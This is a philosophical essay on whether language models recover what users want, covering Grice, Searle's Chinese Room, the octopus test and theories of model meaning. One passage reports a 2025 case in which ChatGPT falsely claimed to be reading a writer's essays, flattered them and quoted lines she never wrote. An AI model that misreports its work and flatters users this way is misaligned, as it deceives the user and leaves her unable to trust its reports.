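# Completing Text and Grasping Intent: What It Means for a Language Model to Understand a Request

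## What a request asks for, and how a language model produces a reply

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models, but people rarely use them to predict text. They ask for a recipe, a repaired spreadsheet or a letter to the landlord, and they expect a reply that fits what they want. Can a program that learned to predict text also work out what somebody wants, and how could anyone tell? Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the wider dispute and find it starkly polarised. Some researchers see real intelligence in the same systems that others consider mere pattern-matchers.

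*Completion* means producing a probable continuation of the text so far, by whatever process. *Intent resolution* means working out the purpose of a message and using it to determine the reply. The two can occur together, because a program might find a probable continuation by working out the purpose. It might also find one without doing so, and both methods can produce the same reply to an ordinary request.

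### What a speaker says, means and wants

A woman at dinner asks her neighbour, "Can you pass the salt?" Taken literally, she is asking whether he is able to. She means for him to hand it to her, and she wants it to make her soup less bland.

Nobody at the table needs to separate these, but they can differ. A physiotherapist who says the same words to a patient with a bad shoulder may be asking only whether the patient is able to do it. And a neighbour who hands over an empty shaker has done what the woman asked, but she still can't salt her soup.

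The best-known account of what it takes to mean something comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957). Grice wanted to analyse what people mean by the things they do, as when a bus conductor rings the bell three times to mean that the bus is full. The conductor can mean this even if the bus still has room. Grice set aside the sense in which spots mean measles, because nobody means anything by the spots, and they mean measles only if the patient has it.

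On Grice's definition, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in a hearer, and intends it to do so through the hearer's recognising that intention. This is a *communicative intention*. Intending to make somebody believe something is not enough. A man might leave another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective suspects its owner, but he would not have told the detective anything. Grice also compares two ways of informing a husband that a Mr Y has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would convince him even if he came across it by accident, but a drawing would convince him only if he took the person showing it to be informing him, and not just doodling.

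The definition covers requests as well as statements. Throwing a pound note out of the window may get a greedy visitor to leave, and so may pointing at the door, but only pointing is a way of asking him to go. Grice adds a condition that is awkward to apply when the hearer is a machine. Recognising the intention must give the hearer a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt as a signal to blush, the grunt would still mean nothing.

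On Grice's account, only part of the dinner guest's purpose belongs to what she means. He counts only the speaker's "primary intention", the effect that the hearer's recognition is supposed to bring about, and excludes any further effect she intends to follow from it. Her meaning therefore includes passing the salt but not improving the soup, and the neighbour with the empty shaker has understood her perfectly. Intent resolution requires more, since the purpose that ought to determine a reply is often the further aim.

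The further aim is still important evidence of what a speaker means. In Grice's example, a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, and nobody brings him a bicycle pump, because his purpose makes it obvious which kind he means.

Speakers also convey things that their words leave out altogether. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called these *implicatures*. A driver stands beside a car that has plainly stopped for good and says he is out of petrol. A passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has said nothing about whether the garage is open or sells petrol, yet the driver sets off on the assumption that it may well be and does. Grice explains this through the Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people will make the contribution that the purpose of the conversation calls for at that stage. He divides it into maxims: give enough information and not too much, say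 only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, be clear. The driver can then reason as follows:

1. She said there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating, so the remark should be relevant to his empty tank.
3. It would be irrelevant unless she thought that the garage was, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell.
4. She knows that he can see this, and has done nothing to stop him thinking it.
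5. So that is what she conveys.

To make this inference, he needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, some background knowledge about garages, and the assumption that she shares all this. She could have blocked it by adding that the garage closes at noon.

Two details of Grice's theory matter for machines. Grice allows that a hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. The five steps are therefore a standard for what the remark conveys, and a hearer, human or not, can meet that standard without following them. Grice also accepts that several suppositions may each make sense of a remark, and that the list of them may be endless. What the speaker conveys is then indeterminate, so a hearer who doesn't find a single right reading hasn't necessarily missed anything.

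The question about the salt is one of the cases the American philosopher John Searle described in *Indirect speech acts* (1979), where a speaker means what she says and also means something more. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wish, but she uses it mainly to make a request. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a sentence like the one about the salt is only a question, which happens to function as a request. On either view, the hearer has to work out from the sentence what the speaker wants done.

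In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979) studied this step through people's replies. The literal meaning comes first logically, because the speaker makes her request by asking a question. A cooperative reply must deal at least with the request. "It's six" is a good answer to "Can you tell me what time it is?", since telling the time shows that one can. A hearer who says only "Yes, I can" has either missed the request or chosen to be difficult. In a study that Clark cites, 31 of 61 students on a Los Angeles campus also answered the literal question, with replies such as "Yes, I can, it's six". In Clark's own five experiments, callers telephoned 950 local merchants with ordinary requests for information. He concluded that speakers sometimes intend the literal question seriously and sometimes as a formality, and that hearers use at least six sources of information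 to judge which.

He also observed that English has settled on certain wordings. "Can you pass the salt?" is a stock form, "Are you able to pass the salt?" is less so, and "Is it the case that you at present have the ability to pass ..." is not idiomatic. The example is therefore a good illustration but a poor test of whether a hearer understands the speaker's intent. A hearer who had simply learned to respond to "Can you" plus a small favour by doing the favour would respond correctly every time, without considering why the speaker wanted the salt.

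In *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin says that a speaker has made a request only if the hearer understands both the meaning of her words and their force, that is, whether they amount to a request, a warning or a promise. He calls this understanding "uptake". A man who shouts "Bull!" to a walker who cannot hear him has not warned the walker. Austin distinguishes uptake from further consequences such as obedience, so an order that the hearer understands and ignores is still an order. Not everyone accepts uptake as a condition. In *Uptake in Action*, De Gaynesford answers recent objections to the analysis that he acknowledges are strong, then revises it to address a problem he raises himself.

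If Austin is right and a chatbot cannot understand, then a user who types what looks like a request has not requested anything of it. She has operated it by pressing keys, as she would a vending machine.

### How a model turns a message into a reply

A language model works on *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one:

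$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the bar means "given". After "To be or not to", a trained model should put most of the probability on "be".

The first stage of training, *pretraining*, adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the probabilities fit real text. The usual measure of misfit over a text of $n$ tokens is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

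For each position, the measure takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and adds the negative natural logarithm of that probability to a total. If "be" came next and the model had given it a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1. If the probability was 0.01, it adds about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The formula scores only how well the model predicts the next token. It has no term for what any writer wanted, and it doesn't specify how the network makes its predictions.

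To produce text, a program runs the model, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token, but chat programs often draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after "Please pass the" a model with a three-word vocabulary gave "salt" 0.6, "butter" 0.3 and "ball" 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At any temperature above zero, the same request can produce different replies on different runs, so a single reply is weak evidence of what a model can do.

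Pretraining yields what Millière and Buckner call a "completion engine", which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Given the question about the salt, it may well continue with a line of dialogue from a novel or four more questions from an English textbook, since such a sentence could plausibly appear in either. Later training, called *post-training*, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of requests with good replies, then on human rankings of alternative replies and, in many recent models, on success at tasks such as mathematics problems. Some researchers argue that this changes what the model aims at. The model still produces a reply by extending a text token by token. The chat program supplies that text, which is the whole conversation with markers showing who wrote each part.

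A language model's output can include instructions for actions as well as conversation. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe agents that consist of a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model in a loop and carries out some of its output as actions, such as running a program or browsing the web. If such an agent misreads a request, it may delete files before the user notices the mistake.

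### Where the intent went

Earlier dialogue systems kept a record of what the user wanted that an engineer could inspect. Clark complained in 1979 that theories of indirect requests made very little use of speakers' goals and plans, and he sided with a group of computer scientists who were trying to change that. Two of them, James Allen and Raymond Perrault, published the classic version of this approach in 1980. Their program acted as the clerk at a railway information desk. It assumed that a traveller wanted either to board a train or to meet one, and it used explicit rules to connect the question to one of these plans. Then it looked for obstacles in the plan that the traveller could not overcome alone. If a traveller asked when the Montreal train left, the program gave both the time and the gate, because boarding a train requires knowing where it is. It therefore responded to what she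 wanted as well as to what she said and meant.

Later commercial assistants used a cruder scheme. *Intent classification* assigned each message one label from a fixed list, and *slot filling* extracted the details. "Book a table for four at seven" became the label "book restaurant", with a party size of 4 and a time of 19:00. The system could not handle requests outside the list, but a person could check the log to see what had gone wrong, such as a complaint labeled as a booking.

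A language model has no such entry. Its designers specify layers, weights and a training objective, but no component labelled "intent". Something inside the trained network might still serve the same purpose. As a model processes a message, each layer produces long lists of numbers, which researchers call *activations*. These are the intermediate results of the calculation, so they must contain whatever the model has extracted from the message at that point.

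One tool for reading activations is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a given piece of information from the activations alone. Millière and Buckner explain the method with an example from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to treat the subject as plural although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each one by whether its subject is singular or plural, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

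To test whether a model relies on information in its activations, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes too. If the model's verbs agreed with their subjects before researchers erased the information about grammatical number, but not afterward, the model was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner report experiments with this result. In principle, the same pair of methods applies to a user's purpose, though a purpose is much harder to label than grammatical number.

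### Three questions that are easy to run together

When people argue about whether a model "understands" a request, they may be asking whether it identifies the user's purpose, whether it acts on that purpose, or whether it has intentions of its own. Answering one of these questions resolves less about the others than people tend to assume.

Recovering a purpose means working it out from the message and its context, and acting on it means letting it affect the reply. A diner who answers "Can you pass the salt?" with "Yes, I can" and goes on eating may have missed the request, or may have understood it and be joking. An onlooker can't tell which from the reply alone. A bad reply therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to recover the purpose. Similarly, a model could give a good reply without recovering the purpose, if it had learned a response to a stock phrase. Separating these cases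 requires testing the model on requests whose familiar wording suggests a purpose other than the actual one, or examining its activations, or preferably both.

Inferring a person's intentions is different from having intentions. The railway program inferred a traveller's plan and answered accordingly, but few people would say that it wanted her to catch her train. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that if a language model really answers questions, as we ordinarily say it does, it must also have the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. On Grice's account, a speaker with no intentions means nothing by its words. If a chatbot has no intentions, its mention of a garage round the corner implicates nothing about petrol, even if every reader correctly infers that the garage sells it. The driver mainly needs the program to work out what he wants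 and act on it. Whether it has intentions would matter more to him if it had made him a promise.

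## The view that a model only continues text

A language model produces every reply by continuing a text, and sceptics hold that this is all it does. On their view, a model that tells a woman how to restart her boiler has produced the sort of text that tends to follow questions about boilers, without working out what she wanted.

Several authors supply parts of the argument, which runs like this:

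1. During pretraining the model receives text and nothing else. It never encounters a boiler, and nobody tells it why the people who wrote about boilers were writing.
2. Text alone doesn't settle what its words are about, or what anyone wanted in writing them.
3. Post-training changes which continuations are probable. A reply that people rate highly earns the same reward whether or not the model has identified their purpose.
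4. Understanding a request means connecting its words to something outside the text: the things it concerns, and the purpose of the person making it.
5. So the model doesn't understand requests. Its replies are often good because people who did understand wrote the text it learned from, and because its readers interpret what it produces.

Much of the dispute is about step 2. The computer scientist Christopher Manning argued in 2022 that text can teach meaning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows something of what the word means. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, replies that this works only for a learner who already understands some of the other words. A learner who knew only how unfamiliar symbols relate to each other could go from "shehnai" to "oboe" and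 from "oboe" to "reed" without connecting any of these words to an actual instrument.

Durt holds a careful version of this view. He separates *co-text*, the text that surrounds a word, from *context*, which also includes the situation, people's behaviour and the world they share. "Your paper is very insightful" can be praise or sarcasm, and the difference may lie entirely outside the text. Models compute with co-text, and even a video reaches them as a sequence of tokens. But people wrote the training text in real situations, and those situations left traces in the text. Durt thinks that models make up for the missing context remarkably well. He asks how far this can go, but doesn't identify a point at which it must fail.

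Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to inferring step 2 merely from the observation that the training data consist of text. Although nothing in that text labels words with their meanings, a statistical analysis can recover variables that its data never list. For example, in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a network trained on plain text had placed "man" and "woman" about as far apart, and in about the same direction, as "king" and "queen".

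The view's slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to probabilities, with no reference to their meaning. Readers find the result coherent because they can't help interpreting a language they know, which gives them the illusion that somebody was telling them something.

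### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument is decades older than the comparison of language models to parrots. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions the stories didn't explicitly answer. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said that the program understood the story.

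In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually he and the rules become so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

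Searle claimed that running a program is never enough by itself to produce thought. He accepted that machines could think, since he took brains to be machines that do, and he allowed that something with the same causal powers might think too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this claim about programs from a broader conclusion he also drew, that human minds are not computer-like information processors. Only the narrower claim matters for whether a language model can understand a request.

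In the *systems reply*, critics at Berkeley argued that the man is only one part of a system, along with the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle's response is to let the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The man then contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so nothing in him does. If a critic insists that the man's head holds two subsystems, one for each language, Searle answers that they are nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He also objects that the systems reply begs the question, because its only evidence of understanding is the good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what's in dispute.

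The same complaint applies to Searle. He assumes that a man must understand whatever any system inside him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that make this doubtful. In the 1940s, Alan Turing wrote a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing the game. If such a person memorised it and produced good moves, it would be odd to say that nothing in the room was playing chess. The philosopher David Cole imagines a person whose neurons are themselves conscious and think only in Chinese, while the person understands English but no Chinese. Neither case proves that the room understands anything, but both make it hard to argue that the system doesn't understand something because the man doesn't.

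The argument faces a further difficulty when it is applied to requests. A man with no English could carry out by hand the railway program of 1980, which inferred travellers' plans from their questions. He would understand nothing, yet travellers who wanted to board a train would still get different replies from those who were meeting one. He would understand just as little if the rules merely looked up stock replies. We therefore can't tell a program that resolves intent from one that doesn't by imagining ourselves in the room, unless resolving intent requires the kind of understanding that Searle denies to all programs. Searle would probably say that it does. He regards talk of an automatic door "understanding" its photocell as a metaphor, and could say the same of the railway program, though its replies would still help travellers find their trains.

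### The octopus and the bear

Searle gives his room perfect answers by stipulation. Bender and her fellow computational linguist Alexander Koller took more of a risk in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), because they described a failure. They treat meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intentions. Each pair in $M$ joins an expression to an intention that somebody can use it to convey. Understanding is then the process of getting from the expression to the intention, which is close to intent resolution, though it leaves out the speaker's further aims. They claim that a system trained only on form, meaning the words without anything the words are about, cannot learn $M$.

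Their illustration has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, chatting through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other. It handles small talk well. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can't build one, though it might get by with a reply like "Cool idea, great job!" She might accept this, but only because she reads meaning into it. Then an angry bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks she has. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't help.

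In an appendix, the two linguists gave the bear message to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Its continuations stayed roughly on topic but would not have helped the sender.

Chat assistants now answer the message easily, telling the user not to run, to back away slowly, to hold up the sticks to look bigger, and to use them to fight only as a last resort. The octopus story was therefore wrong if it was meant as a prediction about language models.

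A sceptic can object that a request for help with a bear is no longer new to a modern model, which has trained on many camping guides, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. The objection is fair, and it means that good advice about bears is weak evidence that a model has grasped someone's predicament. But it also changes the original claim, which was that the octopus would fail because it had never had any contact with bears or sticks, however many messages it overheard. The new claim is that models fail on requests that resemble nothing in their training text. Anyone who defends it needs to say in advance what counts as a resemblance, because almost any success will seem to have a precedent once someone looks for one.

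Another defence is that Bender and Koller's argument was about training on form alone, and they allowed that other kinds of data might supply what was missing. Post-training adds people's judgements of replies, so perhaps the argument never applied to assistants. Grindrod doubts that post-training can make this much difference, because it is a marginal part of training and because GPT-3, without any post-training, beat earlier, specially fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks.

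Or the sceptic can hold that a model could handle every new request and still understand nothing. This is Searle's position, and it is consistent, but the octopus's failure no longer supports it. The story was persuasive because the islander got no help.

### What fixes the meaning of "bat"

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that chatbots produce fluent and informative text, but argue that the text means nothing. In their view, words have meanings on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

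Their main example is a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She might be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Ordinarily, what she has said depends on which she had in mind.

They then make the case harder. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says her sentence. The object is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, and they naturally take her to have said that it is one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though the whole situation favoured the other reading. They offer no survey, but the verdict seems right.

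Two variations deal with speakers who don't have either kind of bat in mind. If Sita overheard the sentence and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her word "bat" means whatever the original speaker's did, and she may not know what that was. If she can see the object but can't tell which kind of bat it is, it would be strange for her to say the sentence.

The same is true of many other words. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker means tall for a five-year-old, and false if she means tall for a human being. Even words with one dictionary meaning depend on a choice of language, since "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. Speakers can't mean whatever they like. Sita, for example, can't use "boot" to mean part of a car if her Canadian listeners have no way of knowing that she means this. But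 Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that without an intention, nothing determines which of the available meanings a word has.

Sita can have these intentions without thinking about vocabulary. She has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, one of them is part of her belief about the window, and that belief makes her speak. Her *implicit intention* consists only of this. They say a model lacks even this because of how it works. The software that divides text into tokens does so by frequency and ignores meaning. It assigns "bat" one number, and hence one vector (a list of numbers), whichever bat the writer meant. The same kind of network can train on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language. Training always rewards predicting tokens, so if a model has any implicit intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.

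Readers therefore find *ersatz meaning* in the output. If an ant traced Sita's sentence in the sand, a passer-by would read it one way or the other by pretending that an English speaker had written it. The same pretence is useful with chatbots. When somebody asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions bats, she will assume that "bats" refers to the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and false, and she learns something true.

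The point about the single vector is correct only when text first enters the network. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) use the word "racket" to explain what happens next. Each layer recomputes a word's vector from the words around it. During training, the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move one way and those near "din" and "banging" move another, because this improves the predictions. Researchers have found separate senses like these in the vectors of BERT, an earlier language model. So a model can have something much like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that neither vector is *about* anything.

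They support this with an imaginary language, English\*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If text in English\* had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and give the same replies. The case is harder to construct than it looks, since what people write about bears depends on what "bear" means. If only that word changed its meaning, the text would change too. To keep the statistics fixed, almost every word would have to change its meaning at once, in a way that gave speakers of English\* their own reasons to write exactly our sentences. But then the sentences they use to satisfy one another's requests would also be exactly ours, so a model that gave useful replies in English would presumably give useful ones in English\*. Perhaps the case shows that a model's words don't refer to particular things, but it gives no reason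 to expect bad answers.

### The user's bat

Suppose a user types, "A bat is stuck in my window. What should I do?" A person wrote these words, so on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own theory "bat" has a definite meaning here. The model has to work out whether the user means the animal, which calls for advice about thick gloves and a wildlife rescue, or the kind used in sports, which calls for advice about loosening the window frame.

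Whether the advice is meaningful is a separate question from whether the request was understood. A robot could deal with the request without using any words, by putting on gloves and releasing the animal. A person who mishears a question can still mean every word of her answer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye remark in passing, citing Bender and Koller, that models cannot interpret other people's communicative intentions, but their argument is about models' outputs. Even if the producer's intentions determine what a sentence means, that doesn't show how well anyone else can recover those intentions. They also make an exception for replies that take their meaning from the user. In their example, "quite tall" is indeterminate in a model's output unless it relies on the preceding prompt.

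Their reasons for denying that models have intentions do bear on interpretation. A system with only one representation of "bat" for both meanings could not tell a trapped animal from trapped equipment, so its advice would suit the user only by luck. Experiments can test whether models work this way, and the vectors for "racket" are evidence against it.

### Meaning without a mind

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful even though it has no communicative intentions. They start from three claims that can't all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. They accept the third because developers train a chatbot towards replies that score well on a model of what human raters preferred, which doesn't commit it to conveying any particular proposition. They reject the second, for people as well as chatbots.

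Slips of the tongue are their best evidence. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. He didn't intend to use that word, but it keeps its usual meaning, so he has said something false and loses the point. Similarly, a doctor who means to remind his child of a test at four o'clock but accidentally sends the message to a nurse can't later claim that the message meant nothing.

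On their account, a speaker has used whichever word her mental vocabulary selected, and the word's identity depends on its history. "Racket" in the sense of a noise began as an imitation of the sound, and the tennis "racket" goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. Sita selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false on this account too. The two theories give different results only for slips, so her example doesn't favour either. A model also selects items, through its activations, and its training connects those items to their history among people. Stone and Stojnić conclude that meaning is "a low bar". A chess program's outputs are moves in chess even though it has no intention of following the rules, and a chatbot's outputs are English in the same way.

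Pronouns are harder for them to explain, since "she" could refer to anyone. They argue that rules of discourse choose the referent. Their evidence is a sentence that people find defective: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners take "her" to refer to Reagan and think the speaker used the wrong pronoun. If they chose the referent by guessing the speaker's intention, they should choose Thatcher, who makes better sense. The example is striking, but other philosophers dispute that rules can settle the reference of every word that depends on context.

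Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from two older theories. The philosopher Gareth Evans described names as belonging to practices with two kinds of participants. *Producers* deal with the thing itself and can add information about it, while *consumers* pick up the name and the information from others. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. He drops Evans's requirement that a speaker intend to take part in the practice, which Evans included mainly to settle which of several people called Aristotle she was talking about.

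The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She holds that a linguistic form survives because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, much as a bee's dance survives because it directs other bees to nectar. She calls this benefit the form's *stabilising function*. On her view, a particular use of a word gets its meaning from that history, regardless of what the speaker has in mind. Words in an ant's trail don't have meaning in this way, because their function plays no part in explaining why they appeared. Neither do words produced by a program that picks each one by looking only at the one before it. Grindrod thinks that a large language model's words do, because training has made the model sensitive to why people use a word where they do. He acknowledges that ambiguous and context-dependent words remain a problem, and that the usual alternatives to intentions, such as pointing or tone of voice,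 are mostly unavailable to a model.

Others give different explanations of where a model's words get their meaning. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, argues that the names a model uses refer through the chain of earlier uses that connects them to their bearers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this explanation and appeals instead to the designers' intentions. Those intentions can explain what a station sign means when it announces delays, but Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody at the company behind a chatbot decides what its sentences are to convey. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, holds that human speech gets meaning from both the speaker and the language, while a model's output gets it only from the language, and that this is enough for the output's meaning to be real.

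None of these authors has shown, or claims to have shown, that a model understands a request. Grindrod sets aside implicature and the question of what acts a model performs with its words. Stone and Stojnić do not assume that chatbots understand a user's mental states. "Yes, I can" is a meaningful English sentence, but it doesn't help someone who has asked "Can you pass the salt?" Millikan's theory does cover requests, because she holds that the imperative exists to produce compliance. This explains why people keep using imperatives, but it leaves open whether a particular hearer has worked out what would count as complying.

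Stone and Stojnić's main example is from 2025, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it called the first one stunning, assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that these sentences must have had meanings, or nobody could call them false. But they were no use to her. Even so, they don't show that the model had mistaken her purpose, since it had offered to look for voice, structure and originality, as an editor would, before it produced flattery.

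### Whether the view predicts any failure

Searle's version predicts no errors, because his story assumes perfect answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the proficiency of chatbots unquestionable, and in the English\* case they hold that a model would produce the same outputs whatever the words meant. Neither argument therefore helps a user judge when a reply will go wrong. This is not an objection to either argument, because a model could lack understanding without its replies showing it, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one even if no shopkeeper can detect the difference.

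A sceptic of this kind also can't treat a model's blunders as evidence for the view, since flawless performance wouldn't count against it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to this mistake when they mention that models answer the same question inconsistently at different times, which they attribute partly to random sampling. Switching the sampling off would make the answers more consistent, but on their theory the answers would mean no more than before.

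Durt's version might predict failures where a request depends on something not reflected in any text. A user who types "Is this one ripe?" without attaching a picture will not get a useful answer. But a person who received the same message couldn't answer it either, so the failure isn't specific to the model.

A sceptic who wants a testable claim has to say how the model arrives at its reply. One such claim is that the model replies with whatever usually follows similar wording, even when details in the message show that the user needs something else. Suppose a user writes, "A bat is stuck in my window and my son's match starts in ten minutes." If most messages about bats in windows concern the animal, this claim predicts that the model will recommend gloves and a wildlife rescue. If the model explains how to free a cricket bat, the sceptic can answer, perhaps correctly, that the word "match"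 often appears near cricket bats. But a sceptic who gives that answer for every detail the model uses correctly has given up the prediction, and could say the same about a model that always worked out what the user needed.

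## The view that predicting text means inferring what people want

People write for reasons, as when a customer complains to get a refund or a cook writes a recipe so that others can bake a cake. A program will predict the next word of either text better if it infers what the author wants. So one can accept that pretraining consists only of predicting text and still think that a model has to learn about purposes to do it well.

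Andreas (2022) defends this view in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argues that a model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers an approximate and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. These representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what she writes. He had good reason to hedge the claim about inference. When he gave a version of GPT-3 an opening sentence whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, the model contradicted it by adding that she always used to make it for them.

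### The author behind the text

Andreas describes the production of text in three steps:

1. Somebody has certain beliefs and desires.
2. Because of these, they form an intention to communicate something.
3. They write words that carry out the intention.

The training data contain only words, but the steps that led to those words leave patterns in them. Hardly anybody believes that rutabagas are sentient, but to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some idea of what else someone who believed it would believe.

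To show how this could work, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles and then had it write its own. Of these, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the rest only with type O. A probe on the network's activations partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time.

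The network had therefore learned about authors without being told about them, because this helped it predict text. It can imitate any of these authors. Andreas asks whether the network as a whole is an agent with communicative intentions, and answers "Clearly not", since it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

Andreas also reviews experiments on real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. This is a rather crude sort of intention, and a unit that only counted kind and unkind words might do nearly as well. Another experiment used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully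 after an ordinary introduction. The figure rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the introductions contained information about the questions, so the change must have come from what they suggested about the person answering.

All these cases concern the author of the text that the model is continuing, but with a request, one person writes the message and another writes the reply. The argument extends to requests only if the people who replied in the training text had usually understood what they were asked, so that their replies depended on the purpose of the message. This is plausible, but it means that a predictor learns about the asker's purpose only as far as the replier understood it. If clerks regularly misunderstood a certain question, a perfect predictor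 would reproduce the misunderstanding.

### Purpose as a hidden variable

We can write the idea as a formula. Let $z$ stand for the *latent intent*, the user's purpose treated as something unobserved that has to be inferred from the message. Then

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{reply} \mid z, \text{message})\; P(z \mid \text{message})$$

The probability of a reply is found by multiplying, for each possible purpose of the request, the probability of the reply given that purpose by the probability of that purpose, and then adding up the results. Statisticians call this a *mixture*.

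*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of the same form to explain an ability of GPT-3. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model would continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it to pick up tasks from examples. Researchers call this ability *in-context learning*. The paper proposes that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that a model must infer to continue the document coherently, and that the model does the same with a prompt. Each new example is evidence for or against each concept, and with enough examples nearly all the probability ends up on the right one.

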